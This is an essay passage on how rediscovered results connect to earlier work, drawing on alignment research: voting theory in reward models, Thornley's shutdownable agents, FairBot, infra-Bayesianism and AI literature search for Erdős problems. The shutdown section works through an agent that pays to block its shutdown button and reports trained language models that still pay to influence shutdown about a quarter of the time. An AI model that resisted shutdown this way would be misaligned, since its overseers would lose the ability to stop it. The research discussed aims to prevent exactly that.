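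Individuals can also preserve diversity by considering several theories at once. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists who each had some degree of confidence in two theories of combustion. In the older theory, burning solids release a substance called phlogiston and should lose mass, while in the newer one they combine with oxygen and should gain mass. Eight of the scientists observed how much gas the reaction took up, which both theories predicted equally well, and another eight observed the change in mass.

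When the two simulated groups told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how confident they were in each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues made the oxygen theory correct and fixed its details in advance, so the simulation shows that the effect of communication can depend on what scientists share, but it doesn't measure how real scientists behave.

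### What "knowledge independence" measures

A very large study of citations might seem to give firmer evidence. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, analysed 53.8 million papers from 1955 to 2017. For each paper, they counted the references that cite no other work in its bibliography (nᵢ) and those that cite at least one (nⱼ), then calculated

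KI = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ)

If a paper has 20 references and 14 of them cite none of the others, its score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. A score of 1 means none of the references cite each other.

Papers with higher scores tended to be more disruptive on the measure that Li and colleagues used to find papers that had displaced their sources. This link held after Yu and colleagues controlled for team size, the age of the references and several other factors. Higher-scoring papers also received fewer citations and took longer to receive them. Average scores have fallen in every discipline over the past six decades.

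Despite its name, the measure doesn't record whether authors worked independently or what they had read. An author who draws on ten unconnected subjects gets the maximum score, and may have read more widely than most. Someone who reads only one small community's papers, which all cite each other, gets a score close to −1. If anything, the results support reading outside your own field.

The causal claim in the title is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues compared papers that were similar on the characteristics they measured, and described this as running randomised controlled trials. But nobody assigned the bibliographies at random, so papers with high scores may also differ in ways they didn't measure. Part of the association may also come from how they define disruption. A paper counts as less disruptive when later authors cite it together with its references, and authors working on a tightly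 connected literature are likely to cite several of its papers together.

### Refine

In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, a programme of about three months at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, to develop new approaches to alignment. He thought existing mentors steered newcomers towards a few established lines of research, and he wanted people who would develop radically different ones. He looked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds".

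Shimi (2022), in *What I Learned Running Refine*, scored the first group at 0 out of 5 on this goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still developing an approach, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before starting. But the participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi planned no further groups, partly because other programmes were training alignment researchers well and he thought his own research was more neglected.

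Refine provides little evidence about whether ignorance helps, because its participants were not very ignorant of the field. Shimi had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, and found that this drew a fairly uniform group with no linguists or sociologists. Some participants already worked in alignment. Refine also had five participants, lasted a few months and had no comparison group, so the result could reflect the choice of participants or a lack of time.

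His own diagnosis suggests that participants needed more knowledge. He thought they should have begun with "a sweeping tour of the state of the art" and spent the early weeks finding holes in existing models of alignment. He now considered these necessary first steps for anyone who wanted to produce worthwhile theoretical research quickly. The mentors had spent much of their effort translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment, and he expected that a deeper understanding of the problem from the start would have made this far easier.

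## What does an old result gain when a new field has different stakes?

A result that was harmless in one field can be a warning in another. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players from their tournament results. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, his ratings rank the players in the same order as their total scores, as an organiser would hope. AI companies now fit much the same model to people's judgements of chatbot answers. In that setting, the same fact means that a company has adopted, perhaps without realising it, a voting rule whose faults voting theorists have argued about since the 18th century.

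Someone who points out what an old theorem means for a new field has done new work. But they may have found the theorem by reading, in which case they knowingly imported it rather than rediscovered it. Alignment researchers have put old results to new uses in training from human feedback, in designing agents that accept shutdown, and in getting programs to cooperate. The three cases differ in who knew the earlier work.

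### A voting rule inside a reward model

To train a chatbot from human feedback, a company shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing its earlier behaviour too much.

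The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when raters differ in ways the model can't see. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a model free to give each answer any score ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

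*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that takes only a few lines. When the model fits the data as well as possible, the share of comparisons it predicts an answer will win equals the share the answer actually wins. The predicted share rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the higher score must also have the higher Borda count.

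Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. In a Borda election, first place earns two points and second place earns one:

| Answer | From the three raters | From the two raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to both B and C. A reward model fitted to these preferences also puts B first. It predicts that a rater would choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% of the raters do. If you remove C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by three to two.

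Officials settle the list of candidates before an election, but a language model generates the candidates during training, often with many versions of the same answer. If we add three paraphrases of A to the example, and raters have no consistent preference among the four versions, each version of A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%. A now comes out ahead, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. This keeps the scores stable when near-duplicates are added, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

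Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who favour A claim to prefer C to B, then A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, and A wins. Voting theorists have long known about this incentive. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that it applies to anyone whose ratings help to train a chatbot.

They also imagined a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose that these users make up 80% of the total and lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the others gain ten. Including it raises the average benefit by

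0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Comparisons don't record how much people care. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison from each rater can't even distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split between strong opposing views. Under some further assumptions, two from each rater can, which gives companies a reason to change how they collect data.

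Siththaranjan's team also tested a partial remedy on a real dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The team's alternative estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses the low end to compare answers. The better of two versions cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

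Even routine data cleaning can change the voting rule. Many developers keep only the majority opinion on each pair before they fit the model, because they regard the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the five-rater example, A beats both other answers, so it now finishes first.

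Older theory doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Borda count never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers to it. But Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can do so if it has to calculate every score from the same limited set of features, because it may misrank a pair that everyone agrees on in order to fit the other pairs better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that elections have separate candidates, while a chatbot's possible answers form a vast, structured space and the chatbot changes as the company collects data.

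Siththaranjan and colleagues knew they were borrowing from voting theory. They named the rule, cited work on its weaknesses, and credited a 2014 paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results. Halpern's team traces the key equation behind Siththaranjan's theorem to Zermelo. They report that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom statisticians name the model, rediscovered it independently, as did Lester Ford.

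The survey also mentions the maximal lottery, an alternative to Borda count. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would win more than half the comparisons against it. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it, but later researchers rediscovered it under at least two other names, one of them in machine learning. A recent training method called Nash learning from human feedback is designed to reach the same solution, and in the five-rater example it would always choose A. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes only one comparison, essentially no method has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning on how much overall benefit is lost.

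Voting theory was slow to reach AI training, even though computer scientists who study voting had held a regular workshop since 2006. AI researchers had been training systems on human comparisons since at least 2017, but in 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues could still write that not much work had connected such training with voting theory. Their paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argues that voting theory should guide this training.

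### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

Thornley's criticism of the supposed coherence theorems focused on completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank any two options. Economists usually make this assumption for convenience. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that designers deliberately drop it.

He wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do nothing to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise work competently. Two theorems, one from Soares and colleagues in 2015 and one of his own, suggest that this is hard. Under their conditions, an agent can be indifferent between a short life and a long one, but the slightest improvement to either gives it a preference, and so a reason to resist or seek shutdown. But both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can still have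 no preference between the two lives, however much one of them improves.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. He proves that, under some other conditions, such an agent behaves as though it were certain it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

For example, suppose an agent earns money for its user, $100 over a long life or $20 over a short one, and each is equally likely. It could spend $5 on blocking the button, which would raise the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary agent compares

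leave the button: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60
block it: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 15 = 87

and blocks it. Thornley's agent compares long lives with long lives and short ones with short ones. Blocking the button leaves the user with $95 instead of $100 in one case and $15 instead of $20 in the other, so the agent leaves it alone.

Thornley says of his project that "we borrow from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering", and he cites Aumann on incomplete preferences and McClennen on resolute choice. Knowing the earlier work also let him choose between definitions. Bewley, and later Wentworth, assumed that an agent with no preference keeps what it has. Thornley instead requires the agent to choose at random, partly because some decisions have no obvious status quo.

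Thornley's purpose also weakens the old objection that resolute choice is irrational. He answers that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it obviously can.

Thornley's contest entry, where he first proposed the idea, also revived a neglected argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell write that Soares's case for agents completing their own preferences had gone undeveloped for more than a year, until the entry suddenly made it interesting. Sami Petersen then answered them in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with theorems to show that incomplete preferences needn't lead an agent into strictly dominated strategies, ones worse than another the agent could have followed.

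Avoiding losses may not be enough to ensure that operators can shut an agent down. Suppose an agent avoids losses by sticking to the first plan it picks, and in that plan nobody presses the shutdown button. It might then defend the plan against its operators. An economist may need to know only that every choice was permissible, but an engineer also has to know what the agent will do after it has chosen.

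In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether designers need such agents at all. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise comply with a shutdown request because the request convinces it that continuing would do harm, or because it cares about what people want. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as proof that AI systems will resist shutdown when it matters. It is less damaging to Thornley's proposal, which is meant as a third line of defence in case designers fail both to make agents do what people want and to make them averse to resisting shutdown.

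Thorstad's other objection is that the method costs too much performance. The early tests took place in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. During training, the agent earns less if it keeps choosing lives of the same length. It can't see which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. The researchers then calculate two scores, where P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l:

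Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)
Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (average coins in a life of length l) / (most coins possible in that length)

If a short life offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin gets a perfect score on both measures. But it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would extend its life and collect 100. The loss grows with the number of coins in the longer life. Thorstad acknowledges that the researchers know their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

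Simple agents learned to score well on both measures in the first gridworld test, by Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. A year later, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models and tested them in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues reported these results:

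| Model | Average probability of paying | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to the new setting. But in theory, these agents should never give anything up to change how long they run. They still do so about a quarter of the time, so you couldn't rely on them to shut down.

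Others have begun to use the same tool. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies it to shutdown in an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Theorists therefore expect both to defect if they play only once. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore considered players that were computer programs able to read each other's code before moving, but he still thought cooperation irrational. Preston McAfee and John Howard each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to one that defects, because the other player's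 program would then defect too.

According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004. He also defined a program equilibrium, a pair of programs in which neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Economists and computer scientists later proved general theorems about which outcomes such programs can sustain.

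Members of LessWrong worked out the same trick and called it quining cooperation, after quines, which are programs that print their own code. By October 2012 Vladimir Slepnev had acknowledged the overlap in a post titled *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. He had looked for earlier work but used the wrong keywords, and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who searched at his request, missed it too. Slepnev found the papers while looking for something else, probably work on decisions with limited computing time. The episode gave him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

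This is an unusually clear case of late rediscovery, because the people involved said what they had known and how they had searched. It also shows that even two capable people searching for an original result can have little chance of finding it if they don't know its name.

Cooperation between exact copies is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

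Slepnev's solution avoids both problems. It uses a program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, this condition seems circular, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that they both cooperate. In a suitable system of arithmetic, if you can prove that "if P has a proof, then P is true", you can prove P.

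Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and write □ for "there is a proof that". The definition of FairBot gives

□A → B and □B → A

A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it follows that

□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the system of arithmetic proves only true statements.

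FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs of limited length, as any real program must.

| Version | What it added | Knowledge of earlier versions |
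|---|---|---|
| McAfee and Howard, 1980s | Cooperation between exact copies | Unclear |
| Tennenholtz, 2004 | The definition of program equilibrium | Unclear |
| LessWrong, by 2012 | Nothing new about exact copies, as far as Slepnev reported | None |
| Slepnev's proof | Cooperation between programs that differ | Apparently none when he devised it |
| Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | PrudentBot and a general theory of such programs | Cited the earlier work |
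| Critch, 2016 | A version for limited computation | Cited the earlier work |

Slepnev's proof is the best candidate here for a case where ignorance helped. He seems to have had it before he read the academic papers, and as far as he knew, academics had not found it. Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues had tried to make cooperation less fragile by looking for mutually consistent strategies, but many games have several such combinations or none.

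Slepnev did, though, have knowledge that others weren't applying to the problem. Barasz and colleagues write that alternative decision theories inspired their work, and LessWrong's members had been developing such theories for years, sometimes using provability logic. Someone who knew that logic and had also read Tennenholtz could have found the same proof, and would have started with a published example of what needed fixing. There is no sign that missing the literature helped Slepnev, though it didn't stop him from having a good idea.

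Economists in the 1980s treated players who could read each other's reasoning as a thought experiment, but AI agents run on code that their owners could reveal. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld call for a game theory of advanced AI because AI agents differ from the agents game theorists usually study. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the FairBot proof again as background for training several agents together.

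Practical versions are cruder. In AXRP's episode 49 (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose code contained a phrase meaning "I will cooperate with you". A program could include the phrase and defect anyway. Requiring a proof of cooperation would be safer, but nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network, so FairBot shows what is possible but developers can't build it into today's agents.

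### Rereading or rediscovery?

New stakes are a good reason to revisit an old result, but they don't make it useful to have missed it. Bradley and Terry were working on the statistics of comparisons, so they rediscovered Zermelo's equation without needing to think about elections. The warning about chatbots came from people who recognised the equation as Borda count and could then look up its faults. Likewise, Thornley saw a way past the shutdown theorems because he knew that others had already learned to do without the assumption of completeness.

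Recognising a new use for a result also takes knowledge of the new field, which specialists in the old one may lack. Voting theorists had long known that near-identical candidates can change the result of a Borda election, but only someone who knew how companies train chatbots could see that paraphrased answers would cause the same problem. If nobody knows both the result and the new field, the field may get the result only by rediscovering it. That is a reason to be glad that LessWrong's members worked out cooperation between copies for themselves, since two of them then searched for earlier work on it and found nothing. It doesn't count against searching, and Slepnev himself responded by asking for help in checking whether the rest of his results were new.

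## How do rediscovered results get connected to the originals?

Game theorists and LessWrong's members built separate literatures on the same subject, and neither group could use the other's results until Slepnev came across the papers on program equilibrium. Once someone connects the two, the younger field gets the older one's proofs and counterexamples, and it can keep its own formulation if that works better. When physicists learned that preferential attachment was Simon's model, they gained his exact solution and kept what they had found out about hubs.

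### Readers who recognise the original

Sometimes a reader simply knows the earlier result. In 2019 three physicists who study neutrinos, Peter Denton, Stephen Parke and Xining Zhang, noticed a formula about matrices (square tables of numbers) and asked the mathematician Terence Tao about it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The formula gives the size of each component of an eigenvector from eigenvalues alone. For a symmetric matrix with two rows it is

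v² · (λ₁ − λ₂) = λ₁ − μ

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues, v is the first component of the eigenvector that belongs to λ₁, and μ is the number left when you delete the first row and column. If the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and μ is 2. So v² is ½.

Terence Tao proved the eigenvector-eigenvalue identity, a formula he hadn't seen before. After the press covered the short paper he wrote with three coauthors, readers sent in earlier appearances of the formula. Within weeks, the four had rewritten the paper as a survey of all the times people had found it. The earliest precursor they knew of dated from 1834.

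That paper had a famous co-author and a wide audience, so it soon reached people who recognised the formula. Most forum posts reach far fewer people. Steinhardt, Redwood's former adviser, has said that if a post doesn't explain how it relates to earlier work, a reader who knows that work can't easily tell whether the post is worth reading. An author who leaves the connection out may therefore put off the readers best able to point it out.

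A commenter on Shimi's defence of reformulation urged people to keep pointing out matches with earlier ideas, but to do so helpfully and not as a "gotcha". He wrote that someone who doesn't know the earlier idea probably sincerely believes they discovered it.

### Surveys and lists

A survey can connect many versions of a result at once. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) connects a family of algorithms from varied fields. Each algorithm keeps a weight for every option and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the option has performed.

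The usual example is a forecaster who answers a yes-or-no question every day with advice from n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. Every day the forecaster follows one expert, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight, then multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small number such as 0.1.

Let M be the number of mistakes you should expect to make and m the number made by the best expert. The total weight shrinks each day by η times your chance of being wrong, so it ends up no higher than n · e^(−ηM). The best expert's weight is part of that total, so

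(1 − η)ᵐ ≤ n · e^(−ηM)

If η is at most ½, taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (1 + η)m + (ln n)/η

With ten experts and η at 0.1, if the best expert is wrong 200 times, you should expect to be wrong at most about 243 times, even without knowing in advance which expert to trust.

The "experts" can also be a player's possible moves in a game or the training examples for a classifier. With training examples, the weights make the next round of training concentrate on those the classifier still gets wrong. Specialists had already noticed that these algorithms and their proofs looked alike. Arora and colleagues gave a single algorithm that yields many of them as special cases, so one proof replaces several. They also proposed teaching it in standard algorithms courses. The unified version has lasted, and *Multiplicative weights update method*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, introduces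 it with the same panel of experts before turning to quantum algorithms.

A survey like this needs someone who knows several fields and has months to spend on it, though it doesn't have to establish who had read whom. Arepo tried to share out this work in a 2024 EA Forum thread that asked for academic counterparts to community concepts. He planned to copy the answers into a spreadsheet that he could keep updating and others could comment on. He asked people not to downvote wrong suggestions, because refuted matches were also useful to record.

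One reader warned that spreadsheets like this almost inevitably go out of date and recommended a wiki, which wouldn't depend on one editor. Arepo asked whether a wiki wouldn't also go out of date. There is little sign that anyone has updated the list since.

The thread's dispute over "Moloch" also illustrates a harder problem. Someone must define a term precisely before any list can settle which academic idea it matches.

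### Rewriting forum work for other readers

Authors who rewrite forum work as a paper have to explain it to readers who don't know the forum's terms but may know the older literature. Researchers have done this with two bodies of alignment theory.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. The agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by its worst case. Statisticians and economists had been doing this for decades under the name of imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel said from the start that they were building on that work, so the basic idea is not a rediscovery.

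Their main addition concerns how such an agent should update. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $1 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so, and you then win $1 if you correctly guess whether it is red or black. If you plan to guess black, you win on black or yellow, a chance of exactly ⅔. If you plan to guess red, you win on red or yellow, a chance that could be as low as ⅓, so you plan to guess black. But if you learn that the ball isn't yellow and update each distribution in the set, black could have no chance, while red has at least ⅓, so you would switch to red and abandon the better plan.

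An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording, for each distribution, what it would have won in the case that didn't happen. If the chance of black is b, the chance of yellow is ⅔ − b, and the agent compares

black: b + (⅔ − b) = ⅔
red: ⅓ + (⅔ − b), which is ⅓ in the worst case

It therefore sticks to its plan. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, is a close precedent for this part. It defines update rules in which the agent holds fixed what it would get if the event hadn't occurred.

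The later papers use terms that outsiders can search for. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calls the sets of distributions "credal sets", the standard name in imprecise probability. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) presents the approach as a generalisation of an existing framework in learning theory, without needing the forum's name for it. This let Appel and Kosoy compare their guarantees with published ones, and they report better bounds in two known settings, though they don't address how much computing the method needs.

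Natural latents come from Wentworth and Lorell's work on why different minds might form the same concepts. Suppose X and Y are two parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas, and Λ is a hidden variable, such as its temperature. In the strictest version, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

I(X; Y | Λ) = 0
H(Λ | X) = H(Λ | Y) = 0

The first is that once you know Λ, X gives you no more information about Y. The second is that you can work out Λ from either part alone.

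Information theorists have studied each condition separately as a way to define what two variables have in common. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner measured the most information a variable can carry while satisfying the second condition, and in 1975 Aaron Wyner measured the least it can carry while satisfying the first. The mutual information between X and Y is always at least the Gács–Körner measure and at most Wyner's. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

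The older work also shows how rarely that happens. Suppose two people see the same coin toss, and each also rolls a private die. They have one bit in common on all three measures. If the second person misreads the coin 1% of the time, the mutual information drops only to 0.92 bits and Wyner's measure to 0.99, but the Gács–Körner measure drops to zero, because the two people can no longer be certain of agreeing on anything.

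Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) allows for such errors. In the example, the coin as the first person saw it still satisfies the first condition exactly and misses the second by only 0.08 bits. Wentworth and Lorell also study when one agent can be sure of expressing its concepts in terms of another's. Their work therefore goes beyond the two classical definitions, but anyone who wants to know when an exact natural latent exists can start from 50-year-old papers.

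### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

AI tools have made searching the literature much easier, and the best-documented trial of them is in mathematics. Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed many problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom also had to decide what some of the problems meant, because Erdős had stated them ambiguously. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

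The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney tried using ChatGPT to check the literature on one of them, and it gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then searched for others. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which they found published solutions that the site hadn't recorded, and ten more with noteworthy partial progress. According to the paper, the solutions are often as scattered as the problems, so it can be hard to know whether someone solved a problem decades ago and most mathematicians forgot.

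OpenAI's staff described this accurately at first. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sébastien Bubeck wrote on 12 October that the model had "solved" one problem by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted the post.

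His mistake made the model's success look like a failure. The model had found papers that a specialist who maintained the list didn't know about, which is what Arepo hoped forum readers would do. Scientific American reports that AI tools have since helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly by searching the literature.

Unlike Arepo's, Bloom's list gives each problem a number and an exact statement, so anyone who finds a relevant paper can show that it answers the question. It also has a community that checks the claims.

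### New proofs with old precedents

AI systems also began to prove things themselves, and some of their proofs repeated published ones. When a system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, Tao noted that in most earlier such cases, someone had later found a solution in the literature. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found these solutions, searched for one to problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the search found no earlier solution, although nobody can prove that none exists.

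*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives later counts from a volunteer-run register. It lists 57 cases in which AI worked with little human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work, and 24 in which someone found it afterwards. So about 30% of the cases with no known precedent at the start turned out to have one. The true share may be higher, since some precedents may not have been found yet. However, "comparable" work is not necessarily the same result, and volunteers mostly hear about successes.

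Google DeepMind's researchers had an AI system and human experts examine 700 problems marked as open. They settled 13, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding published ones. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", because a model might reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone noticing. This makes it hard to say whether AI systems rediscover results at all. A person can usually say whether they had read the original, but nobody can tell from a model's proof whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from training data.

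OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with ten results from its Astra model. One improved the best known limit on how densely spheres can fill spaces of very many dimensions. Miller praised that result in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), but found that its first supposedly new idea, on the second page, had appeared in a 2016 paper that he had co-written and OpenAI didn't cite. He was sure the model had trained on that paper. A Google search for three terms from the argument had returned it as the first hit.

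Howlett describes a second case in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Astra had found a group (a kind of algebraic object) that lacks a property called soficity, and the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper. He blamed the publicity, which included the claim that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

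In both cases the final theorem seems to have been new, and only some steps had precedents. The two sphere-packing papers used the same terms and the search would have taken a minute, so differences in vocabulary don't explain the omission.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a far larger collection, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Nobody seems to have shown in those first days that any of the 372 main results had already been published.

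That is weak evidence that all of them are new. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the result is new, and probably few people have had time to read much of the collection. The solutions to famous problems are probably new, because specialists would have heard of earlier ones. Solutions to less famous problems are more likely to be rediscoveries. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a group theory problem after another review of the list showed that the answer was already in the literature.

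OpenAI has since turned to outside experts for this checking. For another release later in October, it asked groups of them to explain its computer science and physics results and make sure earlier researchers got credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Connecting the proofs to earlier work still takes specialists' time, even though the model produced them in hours.

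### Can these tools see past vocabulary?

Someone looking for an existing solution to an Erdős problem can search with an exact statement, often in terms that the solution also uses. Someone who has just worked out a theory of agency will find it harder to locate the original, because it may describe different objects in another discipline's words.

Tests of search tools are somewhat encouraging. In *LitSearch* (2024), Anirudh Ajith and colleagues collected 597 realistic requests for papers in machine learning and language processing. The best system that matched texts by meaning was about 25 percentage points better than keyword search at getting the right papers into its first five results. But the requests and the papers came from the same fields, so the advantage may not hold when the original result is in a different field.

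Nobody seems to have published a good test of whether search tools can connect rediscovered results to the originals across disciplines. One could take known pairs, such as Wentworth's "weak utility" and the economists' Richter–Peleg utility, describe the newer version without its names, and see whether a tool returns the older paper. Nobody should have connected the pairs online before the tool was trained, or it might just repeat a connection from its training data.

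Even an imperfect search tool changes the choice between searching for a result and deriving it. In the earlier example, where the derivation takes six weeks, a week's search saved time only if it had a better than 20% chance of success. If the search takes an hour, a 0.5% chance is enough, but that hour doesn't include checking the results. If the tool suggests 20 papers and each takes half an hour to rule out, checking them takes ten hours, and the search then needs a 5% chance of success. Most of the time now goes into recognising a match, which still requires some knowledge of the older field.

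### When to search

Searching before you start can save the most work, and you learn a result's known limits before you rely on it. But you are also least likely to know the right search terms at that stage. Reading a published approach may also narrow your ideas too early, as the flawed coffee cup did for Jansson and Smith's engineers. A colleague or an AI tool can reduce that risk by telling you only whether a solution exists, so you can try the problem before reading the solution.

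After a week or two of work, you can describe the problem's structure, which you need to find the same problem stated in different terms. You have not yet done most of the derivation, but you know where you are stuck and can ask a specialist about it.

A search after the derivation can't save the time spent on it, but it is the most likely to succeed because you can now state the result exactly. It can also still prevent a false claim of novelty and turn up counterexamples. But authors have little incentive to look hard for a paper that would make their own result less original. OpenAI missed Miller's paper at this stage, and KoishiChan's searches worked partly because KoishiChan hadn't written the proofs.

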